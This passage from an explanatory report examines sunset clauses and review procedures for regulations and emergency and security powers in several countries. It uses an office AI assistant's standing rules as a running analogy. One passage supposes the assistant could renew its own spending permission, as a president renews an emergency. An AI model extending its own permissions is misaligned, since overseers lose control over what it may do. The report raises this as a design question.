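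Officials have good reason to want the bulk bill. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-125 Fiscal Note* (2025) projected that it would reduce agencies' workload, since they would otherwise have to readopt the year's rules. Lawyers had done most of the useful work on the 2026 bill by reading the rules before the committee voted. In March, one of the committee's ten members voted against the bill, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-083* (2026). In April, the committee voted 8 to 0 on a motion made about a minute after the presentation began, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-083* (2026).

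Tennessee is adding a separate vote for its most expensive rules. From January 2027, a rule that would cost businesses more than $1 million over five years will take effect only if a majority of each full chamber approves it. The law firm Baker Donelson notes in its guide, *New Rules for Making New Rules*, that legislators have yet to settle whether each rule needs its own bill or can share one with others. If rules can be combined, the extra vote may become another bulk approval. The firm also warns that an expensive emergency rule could lapse by accident if legislators held a special session on another subject and ended it without voting on the rule.

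An office manager could apply any of these systems to an AI assistant's standing rules. If the assistant asked once a year whether to keep all of them, the manager could answer in seconds and would probably say yes. Listing only the rules that seem defective would take the assistant longer, but it would give the manager specific decisions to make.

### Ten years in North Carolina

North Carolina gives its rules more time and leaves more of the work to the agencies that wrote them. A 2013 law put the state's code, which then held an estimated 22,500 rules, on a ten-year review cycle. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Periodic review and expiration of existing rules*, the agency decides whether each rule is necessary, publishes its decision, takes public comments for at least 60 days and reports to the Rules Review Commission. If the agency misses the review date, the rule expires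 unless the rule implements federal law or protects certain pension rights.

The procedure also guards against rules lapsing when they should not. If an agency calls a rule unnecessary and someone raises a substantive objection, the commission must classify the rule as necessary. The commission can also extend the deadline if it sees good reason.

In the first round, agencies sorted their rules into three classes. They removed the unnecessary ones. Necessary rules that had received public comment had to go through the full procedure for adopting a new rule, which the state calls readoption. Necessary rules that had received no comment stayed in the code.

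By 2019 agencies had reviewed 19,361 rules. They had removed 2,008 (10.4 per cent), sent 5,542 (28.6 per cent) to readoption and kept 11,811 (61 per cent) automatically. These are the commission's counts, as reported by the John Locke Foundation, a think tank that campaigned for the law. Agencies can readopt a rule without changing it, so the 5,542 probably include many rules whose text stayed the same.

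*Periodic Review and Expiration of Existing Rules* (2024), a later presentation by the North Carolina Office of Administrative Hearings, gives a higher removal rate of 13 per cent, without counts. It may use old figures, because its percentages nearly match an interim total from August 2017, which the John Locke Foundation also published, when agencies had removed 1,428 of 11,361 rules. The removal rate fell during the round, from about 12 per cent of the rules reviewed before 2018 to 6 per cent of those reviewed afterwards. The later reviews covered different rules, so this was not a decline from one cycle to the next.

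Agencies also varied widely around this average. A table from the North Carolina General Assembly covers the first 8,017 rules, a total the John Locke Foundation (2016) reported in October of that year. The State Human Resources Commission had 4 per cent of these rules but accounted for 143 of the 871 removals. The boards for electrical contractors and for plumbing, heating and fire-sprinkler contractors kept all 126 of their rules without readopting any. The podiatry board sent 36 of its 38 rules to readoption. The barber board found more than half its rules unnecessary, according to Carolina Journal.

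Some boards may have started with better rules. But it's hard to believe that two contractors' boards had no rules worth removing when the barbers could drop half of theirs, so the reviewer's attitude probably mattered a good deal. Under the original law, a board that wanted to avoid work could keep any rule that had attracted no comment.

This option let through some of the easiest cases. The John Locke Foundation reported that in 2023 the state official who maintains the code testified that it contained more than 1,000 rules whose authorising statutes the legislature had repealed. These rules had legally ended with their statutes, but the official could delete one only after the agency reported it, and agencies hadn't. Agencies could find these rules by checking whether the statute still existed, without judging costs or benefits. Similarly, a look at the office's folders would show whether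 the assistant's rule "Invoices are kept in the 2025 folder" is still true.

Other rules survived because nobody knew enough to remove them. Carolina Journal reported that when a member of the Rules Review Commission asked agency heads what a particular rule was, many said they weren't sure and that it had always been there. Oxford kept its oath against Henry Symeonis for a similar reason.

In 2019 the legislature unanimously abolished the automatic class, so agencies must now readopt every rule they want to keep. In the first round, this would have raised the number of readoptions from 5,542 to 17,353. The statute excuses agencies from preparing a new cost estimate when they leave a rule unchanged or make it less burdensome. That is sensible for harmless rules, but it also makes leaving a rule as it is less work than strengthening it. The Rules Review Commission may exempt rules from review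 if an agency has adopted or amended them within the past ten years, but only one request had succeeded by early 2024, according to the North Carolina Office of Administrative Hearings.

### Australia's ten-year limit and its postponements

Australia uses a similar period for federal legislative instruments, the rules and orders that ministers and agencies make under an Act of parliament. The federal parliament adopted automatic expiry in 2003. According to Argument's *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?*, New South Wales, Queensland, South Australia and Victoria already had it, in some cases since the 1980s. A federal instrument now expires on the first 1 April or 1 October on or after the tenth anniversary of its registration, unless it is exempt or the government changes the date.

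The two fixed days make the work easier to plan. Officials give parliament a list of expiring instruments well over a year in advance. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Sunsetting lists* shows 311 instruments on the October 2025 list and 212 on the April 2026 list. These were the numbers when officials prepared the lists, and they change as agencies repeal instruments or obtain new dates. An instrument can contain many separate rules, so the totals are not directly comparable with North Carolina's.

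An agency that still needs an instrument can remake it, ask the Attorney-General's Department for a deferral, or have the expiry date moved so that officials can examine related instruments together, which the government calls a thematic review. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025), an agency whose request for a deferral fails must urgently remake the instrument before it expires. An agency that no longer needs an instrument should repeal it without waiting for the expiry date.

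Deferrals can keep a rule from lapsing wrongly when its review runs late, but they can also let officials postpone a decision they could have made on time. According to the Federal Register of Legislation, for example, Australia's standard for handling reports from public-sector whistleblowers was due to end in April 2024, but a certificate extended it by two years. A thematic review, which considers related rules together, is easier to justify because the usefulness of one rule often depends on another. The office manager might likewise review the invoice limit and the printer permission together, since both concern how much the assistant may spend on its own.

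The *2021-2022 Review of the Legislation Act 2003*, by the Attorney-General's Department, found the Australian framework still fit for purpose but recommended amendments. This conclusion covers the whole system for managing legislation, so it is only weak evidence that the expiry dates produce good decisions.

### Why five-year limits did little in Germany

Some German states went further than Australia and put a general five-year limit on both statutes and regulations, hoping to reduce the burden of regulation. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005), a study for the Bertelsmann Foundation, examined the German approach alongside experience in nine other countries and the EU. It concluded that expiry dates and review clauses had so far done little to reduce regulatory burdens anywhere.

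Their first explanation is political. An expiry date formally puts the burden of proof on a rule's supporters, but it also gives them a deadline to mobilise for. Ministries, specialist agencies and interest groups already know the subject and have worked together, while officials with a general brief to cut regulation have few such allies. This matches the history of American licensing boards, whose members could usually count on a bill to renew their board.

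The second explanation is that most evaluations measured a rule against its own aim, such as safer workplaces or cleaner rivers, and paid little attention to the cost of complying with it. A rule can pass that test and still not be worth keeping. The assistant's rule "Book only refundable fares" will always achieve its immediate aim, because every ticket will be refundable. It would be more useful to ask how much extra the office pays for those tickets and how often anyone cancels a trip.

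Wegrich and colleagues therefore recommended making costs a standard part of each evaluation and creating stronger central bodies to support the case about costs. They drew mainly on published research and a survey of national practice, and noted that there was little solid evidence on how these clauses worked. Their findings are more than twenty years old, but their explanations fit the later record in North Carolina well. Agencies there judged their own rules and could keep most of them without a fresh look.

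### When everything expires at once

When Colorado adopted expiry dates for regulations, it went through its existing rules department by department between 1979 and 1984 rather than ending them all on one day, according to *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*. Three later governments faced, or tried to create, a deadline covering far more rules.

In Idaho, regulations expire each year unless the legislature extends them. In April 2019 the two chambers disagreed over their powers to approve new rules and adjourned without passing the usual extension bill. The state's entire regulatory code, more than 8,000 pages, was therefore due to expire on 1 July.

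The lapse gave the governor, Brad Little, unusual power. An agency normally must follow a formal procedure to repeal a rule, but now it could end one by not reissuing it. Little's administration reissued most of the code as temporary rules and dropped or simplified a large part of it. The bulk reissue kept the state running, although nobody could have examined the whole code closely in under three months. The Cicero Institute treats Idaho as an executive-led reset and considers it too recent to evaluate fully.

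In September 2022, the British government introduced a bill under which most of the EU law that Britain had kept after Brexit would expire on 31 December 2023. The bill would have let ministers save, replace or rewrite a law before then, often with little involvement from Parliament. The deadline would also have strengthened ministers because they could have ended a law by doing nothing.

The government did not have a complete list of the laws concerned. Its count rose from about 2,400 to roughly 4,800 as officials kept searching. A law that nobody had found would have lapsed without anyone deciding to end it. In May 2023 the government replaced the general expiry with a list of about 600 laws to revoke, and everything else stayed in force. Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, said departments had been focusing on what to preserve before the deadline rather than on meaningful reform.

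Any plan to put expiry dates on existing rules therefore needs an inventory of those rules first. The office assistant's rules could be in an instruction file, in saved permissions and in the agent's own notes, and rewriting the whole instruction file would miss rules stored in the other two places.

The third case began in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, when the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that put expiry dates on most of its regulations. Officials would have to assess each regulation within ten years of its adoption, or within five years if it was already old. Any regulation they failed to assess would expire. The John Locke Foundation noted with approval that the department cited North Carolina's results in support of the rule.

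The 2021 rule would have let later health secretaries remove a regulation by not reviewing it. Repealing a federal regulation normally requires a public proposal, a comment period and reasons that a court can examine. Local governments and non-profit groups sued, and the Biden administration delayed the rule and then withdrew it in 2022, before it took effect. The department concluded that its previous leaders had badly underestimated the time and staff the reviews would need.

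In all three cases the deadline gave power to the executive, because the executive controlled the staff and the procedure for saving rules. The usual argument for expiry dates, that they make officials justify a rule to somebody else, fails if the same officials can end the rule by missing the deadline.

### The 2025 energy order and an alternative

President Trump returned to the idea in April 2025 with an executive order titled *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*. It directed a group of energy and environmental agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to write expiry dates into many of their regulations. Existing regulations would expire after one year and new ones after no more than five. Before a regulation expired, the agency would ask the public about its costs and benefits. If the agency found the regulation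 worth keeping, it could extend it any number of times, by up to five years each time. The order exempted permitting systems authorised by statute.

An executive order cannot itself amend regulations, so the agencies had to add the dates through their own rules, which opponents can challenge in court. The design shares the main weakness of the health department's rule, since the agency runs the review and the regulation ends if the agency does nothing. The one-year period makes that weakness worse. North Carolina gave its agencies ten years to review the code and still found that they had skipped most of the work.

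Regulators have to estimate a regulation's costs and benefits before it takes effect, when they know least about it, and they seldom revisit the estimate, despite several presidents' efforts to make them. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that Congress require an independent review, at regular intervals, of regulations with a large economic effect. A regulation would not expire merely because a date had passed.

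Manns considers several possible reviewers, including the agencies themselves, Congress's audit office, the White House office that oversees regulation and an entirely new agency. Manns argues that the best choice may be each agency's inspector general, who already investigates the agency from within but works independently of its leaders. If the inspector general found that a regulation did more harm than good in practice, the agency would have to rescind it, change it or publish a new justification with updated figures.

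A regulation would survive under this plan if the reviewer never got to it. Despite its name, Manns's proposal is therefore close to a review clause, but with a penalty for failing the review. It reduces the risk of wrongful lapse and prevents the agency from ending a rule through neglect. It also limits the workload to the regulations where a careful review is most likely to be worthwhile. The main danger is that the reviewer falls behind, because nothing would then force a decision. An agency could also satisfy the requirement with a weak new justification, unless someone had the power to reject it. Manns suggests a pilot study before wider use, which is a reasonable way to find out how serious these problems are.

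### Whether expiry removes more rules than a duty to review

The best-known comparison supports sunset provisions. In 2012 the economists Russell Sobel and John Dove compared how all 50 states review regulations for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. The John Locke Foundation reports that states with sunset provisions had less regulation on all six of the study's measures, and that the relationship was statistically significant for each. Which branch of government carried out the reviews mattered little, and there was only weak evidence that most types of review had an effect.

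This suggests that a duty to review achieves less when nothing happens to a rule that fails or misses its review. But Sobel and Dove compared how much regulation states had, not what share of rules each procedure removed. States that dislike regulation may be more likely to adopt sunset provisions and may also write fewer rules. Sobel and Dove's result is also hard to reconcile with the renewal bills in Utah and Tennessee, which remove almost no rules. If the deadlines reduce regulation there, they probably do so mainly by discouraging agencies from proposing rules or by making them negotiate beforehand. The gain in income that Jones and Quandt estimate for Tennessee would need a similar explanation.

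The available removal rates vary more between kinds of expiry than a simple contrast between expiry and review clauses would suggest. Colorado's bulk renewal in 2025 dropped provisions from under 1 per cent of rule sets. North Carolina's agencies removed about 10 per cent of their rules when they had to classify each one. Some of that gap arises because Colorado's lawyers examine new rules, while North Carolina's agencies were clearing out decades of old ones. But North Carolina also required a separate answer for every rule, which Utah's one-sentence renewal does not.

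## Emergency and security powers granted for a limited time

Legislatures put an expiry date on a regulation because it may stop being useful, but on an emergency power because that power normally belongs to parliament or the courts. In a crisis, ministers may make law without a vote, or police may hold a suspect for days without charge. The date is meant to hand those decisions back once the danger has passed. An emergency power can therefore be due to end even if it works well, so reviewers have to ask whether the emergency continues as well as whether the police find the power useful.

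### The shortest time limits

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has one of the strictest limits. It lets ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, but the regulations lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers present them to Parliament if both Houses haven't approved them by then. The Houses can also amend them, which is unusual for rules made by ministers. Ministers can issue the same regulations again after the 30 days, but each new set needs another vote.

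No government has ever used the emergency powers in the 2004 Act. When Covid-19 reached Britain in early 2020, the government relied instead on a new law and an older public-health statute, both of which gave Parliament less control than the 2004 Act would have. Ministers argued that the 2004 Act was meant for emergencies that arrive too suddenly for Parliament to legislate. A strict time limit does little good if a government can get similar powers from a law with a looser one.

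### Twenty-six years of a temporary Act

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people during a campaign by the Provisional IRA. Within days Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, taking the bill through all its stages in a single sitting. Its measures, which the home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called "draconian", were to last six months. They allowed him to ban organisations and exclude people from Great Britain, and allowed the police to hold suspects for up to seven days.

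The IRA had declared a ceasefire by the time the first renewal came up in May 1975. Parliament renewed the Act anyway because the violence might resume, and in January 1976 it did. Ní Cheallacháin's *The Normalisation of Emergency Powers* points out that deaths in the conflict had dropped a long way by 1977 and never returned to the level of the early 1970s. Parliament still renewed the powers, usually for a year at a time, and passed replacement Acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989.

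The Terrorism Act 2000 made most of the powers permanent. It replaced their expiry date with a review clause, under which ministers still had to report to Parliament every year on how the law was working. Some extra powers for Northern Ireland kept annual renewal and a five-year limit. One of the original powers, to exclude people from Great Britain, had already lapsed in 1998 because a new government chose not to renew it.

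Attention declined quickly after 1974. The main debate on the original bill lasted six hours and included 42 speeches. The renewal debates averaged 13 speeches and lasted no more than two hours, and mostly the same few opponents attended each time. Ní Cheallacháin also counted who spoke in 85 debates on counterterrorism between 1973 and 2019. Of the 667 MPs who took part, half spoke in only one debate, usually just after an attack, and a fifth spoke in four or more.

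A short debate does not prove neglect, since MPs who have already argued over a power have less to learn about it. The content of the debates is more revealing, because MPs never settled whether the powers were supposed to end political violence, keep it at a tolerable level or express condemnation of it. When violence fell, supporters of the Act took this as evidence that the powers worked and should stay, while opponents took it as evidence that the country no longer needed them. A rise in violence would have given supporters an even stronger argument, so no figure on violence could have persuaded them to let the powers lapse.

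Opponents won some safeguards, and Ní Cheallacháin credits Parliament with blocking some further powers. But most of the scrutiny went into improving reviews and appeals, which made the powers look more like ordinary law. In 1983 Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the legislation for the government, concluded that it made little sense to have special measures against terrorism from only one source. Limiting them to Northern Ireland also made the law look anti-Irish. He recommended extending the powers to international terrorism, and Parliament did so. The government had told Jellicoe to accept the continuing need for legislation against terrorism, so he could suggest changes to the powers but could hardly recommend ending them.

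### How closely Parliament looks at a renewal

The pattern continued after 2000. Ministers normally renew a British security power by putting an order before Parliament, which each House can accept or reject. Procedure often limits the debate to 90 minutes, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, part of a project on how Britain reviews its counterterrorism laws.

In 2003 the House of Lords debated whether to renew a power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely without trial. Four members spoke, including the minister who had proposed the renewal. The power ended in 2005, mainly because Britain's highest court had ruled in December 2004 that it was incompatible with human rights. Parliament replaced it with control orders, which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet. Only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, in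 2006.

Parliament did not always use the time it had. In 2016 a Commons committee spent 32 minutes debating whether to renew the successor to control orders for another five years. Richard Arkless, a new member, complained that nobody had explained how the measures had worked over the previous five years, as he had expected.

Baroness Neville-Jones made a similar complaint in 2009, in the debate on renewing a power to hold terrorist suspects for 28 days before charging them. She said she could not support a change on the basis of a short debate with so little information about the threat. Such uncertainty favours renewal, because members who don't know how dangerous a lapse would be have good reason to avoid one.

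The 28-day power did lapse in January 2011. The government elected in 2010 had renewed it for only six months while it reviewed counterterrorism law, with outside oversight from Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor. Police had not held anyone for more than 14 days since 2007, and the government let the limit fall back to 14 days. This looks much more like real reconsideration than Ireland's renewal of seven unused provisions in 2025. It also depended on a change of government, since the new ministers had no need to defend the old policy.

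### American emergencies that the president renews

In 1973 a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force. According to Little, writing for History.com, one dated from the 1933 banking crisis under Franklin Roosevelt, one from Harry Truman's presidency, and Richard Nixon had declared the other two. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set an expiry date for future ones.

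Under the Act, a president who declares an emergency can use special powers in many other statutes. The emergency ends after a year unless, in the 90 days before the anniversary, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. Congress does not have to approve. The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty.

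The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by passing a resolution in both chambers, which the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress could not overrule executive actions with such resolutions. Two years later Congress changed the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to end an emergency if the president objects. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

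The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists at least 45 emergencies that were declared or renewed in the year before its June 2026 update. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a slightly higher total. The oldest emergency dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis in Tehran.

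Congress ended only one emergency on the list, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023. President Biden signed the resolution, and his administration had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

The notices renewing national emergencies show little sign of inquiry. George W. Bush declared an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and his successors have continued it. The 2024 notice, which CounselStack reproduces, justifies the renewal with the clause "Because the terrorist threat continues". Trump renewed the emergency in September 2026, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). That November, four renewals appeared in the record of a day when the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed,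 and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026).

Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions. Ending the Iranian emergency would remove the authority for measures that many members of Congress support, so Congress's silence probably reflects some agreement. But if the sanctions are long-term policy, Congress could put them in ordinary law.

The yearly renewal date does have some effect. Emergencies over swine flu in 2009, and over the electricity grid and critical minerals in 2020, appear to have lapsed because nobody renewed them. In the two 2020 cases, the anniversary fell after a new president had taken office. One of the Iranian emergencies lapsed by accident. The White House renewed it in January 2017, two months before its usual date in March, and did not issue the next notice until March 2018. The Brennan Center notes that the emergency had technically lapsed for two months,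 but the government carried on as if it were still in force.

Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency expires by default, but the president, who holds the emergency powers, can prevent this with a short notice. The office assistant would be in the same position if it could extend its own permission to reorder printer supplies. Anyone designing a renewal process has to decide whether an agent should ever be allowed to do that.

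### Unused powers in Canada and Australia

Canada let two security powers lapse in 2007. Its Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 had allowed police to arrest people to prevent a terrorist attack, and judges to compel people to answer questions about terrorism. Police had never used the arrest power. Prosecutors had tried to hold one compulsory hearing, over the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight, but it never took place.

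Both powers were due to expire in early 2007 unless each House of Parliament passed a resolution to extend them. The minority Conservative government proposed a three-year extension, but the opposition parties defeated the motion in the House of Commons by 159 votes to 124.

A parliamentary subcommittee had recommended keeping the powers with some new limits, but the 2001 Act did not allow members to amend the resolution, so they had to accept the powers unchanged or lose them. A narrower version might have lasted longer. In 2013, under a majority government, Parliament restored both lapsed powers with another five-year limit.

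Australia took much longer to remove a power it had never used. A 2003 law let its domestic intelligence agency question people about terrorism and, under a separate warrant, detain them for up to a week, even if they were not suspects. The law was due to expire after three years, but Parliament renewed it in 2006 for ten more years after a committee review.

In 2012 Bret Walker, Australia's first Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, recommended abolishing the power of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, to detain people for questioning. The monitor is a lawyer outside the security agencies who can see secret material. ASIO had never detained anyone under the power, and Walker did not think it was necessary. Parliament still extended the expiry date several times before it abolished the power in 2020, and it kept a revised form of compulsory questioning. The independent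 review seems to have helped, but ministers took eight years to act on it.

### Surveillance powers from the Patriot Act

American surveillance law offers better evidence that an expiry date can force changes. In October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It kept expiry dates on the other two, including section 215, which let investigators demand business records. It also kept an expiry date on a third power, which came from a later law.

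For several years Congress extended these three with few changes. It knew too little to do much else, because the government was secretly using section 215 to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, disclosed the programme in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then examined classified files and found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

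The provisions next expired on 1 June 2015 and lapsed for about a day before Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection and renewed the powers in narrower form. The deadline mattered because the government could not keep section 215 without a vote. But the 2011 deadline had passed without such reform, before the leak and the board's report gave Congress the evidence it had lacked.

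In March 2020 all three provisions lapsed again. The House and Senate passed different bills to renew them, Trump threatened a veto, and the chambers never agreed on a final text. The business-records power reverted to the much narrower version that existed before the Patriot Act. The lapsed powers still applied to investigations that had begun before the deadline.

### Section 702 and its April 2026 deadline

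Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a larger programme, lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The agencies also collect messages between those foreigners and Americans, and officials can then search the database for an American's messages without showing a court probable cause of wrongdoing.

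Congress created the FISA Section 702 surveillance power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 law extended it for only two years, to April 2026, whereas earlier renewal cycles had exceeded five years (Marquis, 2025, *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*).

As that date approached, the House rejected both an 18-month extension without changes and a five-year extension with some changes. The main disagreement, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, was whether agencies should need a warrant to look at Americans' messages. Congress passed a stopgap extension to 30 April and then, at the last minute, another for 45 days, according to Fox News' *FISA showdown*.

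By early June a three-year deal with moderate reforms looked possible. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for using his post to attack the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally support the intelligence agencies refused to renew the surveillance power while Pulte was the choice, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). On 5 June seven Republicans joined Democrats to defeat a procedural vote in the Senate, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Six days later the House failed to pass another short extension as members left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

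Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June. It was the first meaningful lapse in the programme's history, according to Newsday. In 2024 the Senate missed the deadline only briefly.

Collection continued the next day. A special court approves the programme once a year, and the law lets collection continue until the court's latest approval expires. The court had given that approval in March, so agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to hand over data risk fines of $250,000 a day. Similarly, if the assistant had placed a year's standing order for toner before its printer permission lapsed, the toner would keep arriving.

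This arrangement makes a lapse much safer, but it also weakens the deadline. Glenn Gerstell, the National Security Agency's former top lawyer, told NPR that the lapse was not a "horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who wants more privacy protection, also considered the security risks limited. Because collection was guaranteed for nine months, neither side had to compromise in June.

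Congress had still not renewed the power by 20 November 2026. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took over. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has sought a warrant requirement for years, opposed renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to winning them (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

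Campaigners feared that leaders would put the renewal into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter against this from 27 groups, and Guariglia (2026), in *EFF to Congress*, made the same objection for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Congress had already used the defence bill in December 2023 to extend Section 702 for four months. Members have little chance to reject or amend a renewal inside a bill of that size, which is much the same weakness as in Utah's bulk renewal of regulations.

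The 2026 lapse did not result from a finding that the programme was unnecessary. In that way it resembles the fight over the Texas Medical Board, where a politician used a deadline to win something else. But the dispute over Pulte was more relevant to the decision at hand. Legislators who grant a dangerous power temporarily have good reason to care who will hold it, and an expiry date lets them withdraw it when the holder changes.

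### Reviewing pandemic powers

Britain's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, six days after the government introduced the bill. It covered many subjects, including sick pay, court hearings by video, evictions and the registration of deaths. Most of its temporary provisions were to expire after two years.

The Act also required ministers to report every two months on how they were using it, and it gave the House of Commons a vote every six months on whether to continue its temporary provisions. If the Commons voted against continuing them, ministers would have to end them within 21 days. If no vote took place, the provisions would remain in force. The six-monthly procedure was therefore closer to a review clause with a compulsory vote than to a sunset clause.

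MPs approved the first motion in September 2020 by 330 votes to 24, after a debate of about an hour and a half. They approved the second in March 2021 by 484 to 76, and the third in October 2021 without a recorded vote. Many MPs were unhappy with particular powers, but the motion covered all the temporary provisions together. Before the first vote, the Speaker refused to allow amendments because, under the Act, MPs could only keep the provisions or end them.

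The Act included a power to detain people who might be infectious. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act and found that all of them were wrong, mostly because police had confused the Act with other lockdown rules. Later reviews found the same. MPs had this evidence before the first two votes, but they could not end the detention power without also ending help with sick pay and remote court hearings.

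The reviews still had some value. Ministers ended twelve provisions after the first year and more that autumn, including the detention power. The main two-year limit also worked as intended. Most of the remaining temporary provisions ended in March 2022, and ministers extended only a few, for six months. By the test Molloy and colleagues take from John Finn, the Act did fairly well on information, because of the regular reports, but badly on deliberation.

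The votes also did not cover the rules that affected people most. Ministers imposed the lockdowns mainly through regulations under a 1984 public-health law. They usually brought these into force immediately and asked Parliament to approve them up to four weeks later. Parliament sometimes voted on regulations that ministers had already replaced.

### Whether the date makes the exceptional normal

Critics argue that an expiry date helps a government pass a law that legislators would otherwise resist, an effect that Gersen's theory of temporary legislation also allows for. They also argue that repeated renewal makes an exceptional power seem ordinary.

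The first charge is difficult to test. Jenkins's bill had "Temporary Provisions" in its title, which may have reassured some MPs. But Parliament passed it eight days after bombs had killed 21 people, and might well have passed a permanent law instead. In that case the expiry date did no harm and gave opponents a yearly chance to object.

There is better evidence for the second. In Britain, the 1974 powers grew from a response to one campaign into permanent law against terrorism of every kind. Renewal was probably not the only cause, because terrorism continued and many countries without expiry dates also widened their laws. Still, the regular votes let each government say that Parliament had approved the powers many times, even when few members had attended.

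Defenders of sunset clauses point to what legislators have won at renewal, and their best example is the end of bulk phone-record collection. They also cite the 2024 renewal of Section 702, which made 56 changes to the programme. But CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* reported in 2026 that supporters and critics disagreed about how to interpret the resulting numbers. Marquis had suggested that the 2024 reforms might help win the next renewal without further changes. That did not work in 2026, but the reasoning shows how safeguards won at one renewal can be used to argue against examining the next one closely. Ní Cheallacháin found much the same in the British debates.

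The record is easier to understand when the cases are set beside each other.

| Power | Who decides on renewal | Can they change the terms? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK 1974 Act and successors | Parliament, on a minister's order | No | Mostly renewed until permanent law replaced it |
| US national emergencies | The president | Yes | At least 45 in force, the oldest from 1979 |
| Canada's 2001 powers | Parliament, on a government motion | No | Lapsed in 2007, restored in 2013 |
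| Australia's detention power | Parliament, by a new law | Yes | Abolished in 2020 |
| US Patriot Act provisions | Congress, by a new law | Yes | Narrowed in 2015, lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | Congress, by a new law | Yes | Amended in 2024, lapsed in 2026 |
| UK Coronavirus Act | House of Commons, every six months | No | Continued three times; most provisions ended after two years |

Who decides on renewal seems to matter most. A vote in parliament is not enough on its own, because a British government with a majority can nearly always pass its own renewal order. Canada's minority government could not, and American presidents cannot control Congress in the same way. Renewal is uncertain only when someone outside the power-holder's control can refuse it. New ministers can also refuse, as they did with 28-day detention and the power of exclusion.

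When legislators have doubts about a power but cannot amend it, they usually keep all of it, as in the votes on the Coronavirus Act, because ending it seems too risky. Occasionally they drop all of it, as in Canada, although many of them would have accepted a narrower power. Neither outcome fits their wishes well. The American powers came up for renewal through ordinary bills, which legislators could amend, and those bills produced most of the detailed reforms.

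The need for evidence is harder to meet for security powers than for licensing boards, because much of the evidence is secret and the agencies that hold it want to keep the power. An independent reviewer with access to classified files can reduce this problem, as the American oversight board did with phone records and Walker did in Australia. The reviewer must also be free to recommend ending the power. Lord Jellicoe was independent of the police, but the government had ruled out ending the power, so a careful review was most likely to lead to a better-drafted power that lasted longer.

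## What an expiry date does to the making and renewing of laws

An expiry date can make a law easier to pass, because some legislators will vote for a temporary measure that they would reject as a permanent one. Once the measure is in force, they may find it easier to renew than it was to pass. If both effects are strong, a date meant to limit a law could help create one that lasts. The legal scholar Emily Berman calls this the "sunset paradox".

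### Whether a date helps a law to pass

The most direct test covers bills in the 110th US Congress (2007–2008). Simply comparing bills with and without expiry dates would be misleading, because sponsors may add a date to save a bill that already seems unlikely to pass. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) therefore looked for something that affects whether a sponsor adds a date but is otherwise unconnected to the bill's success, and chose the number of children the legislator had.

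Fagan and Bilgel estimate that an expiry date raises a bill's chance of passage by 60 per cent on average, and by about 20 per cent for the bills that already had one. These appear to be percentage points, since the method estimates probabilities. The higher figure is very hard to believe. Only a few per cent of bills become law in a typical Congress, so adding an expiry date would make a bill with almost no chance more likely than not to pass. The method's use of family size is also doubtful, because children could influence which bills a member sponsors. Ebonya Washington, whose work Fagan and Bilgel cite, found that having daughters affects how members of Congress vote. The 20 per cent estimate is more plausible, but it comes from the same method.

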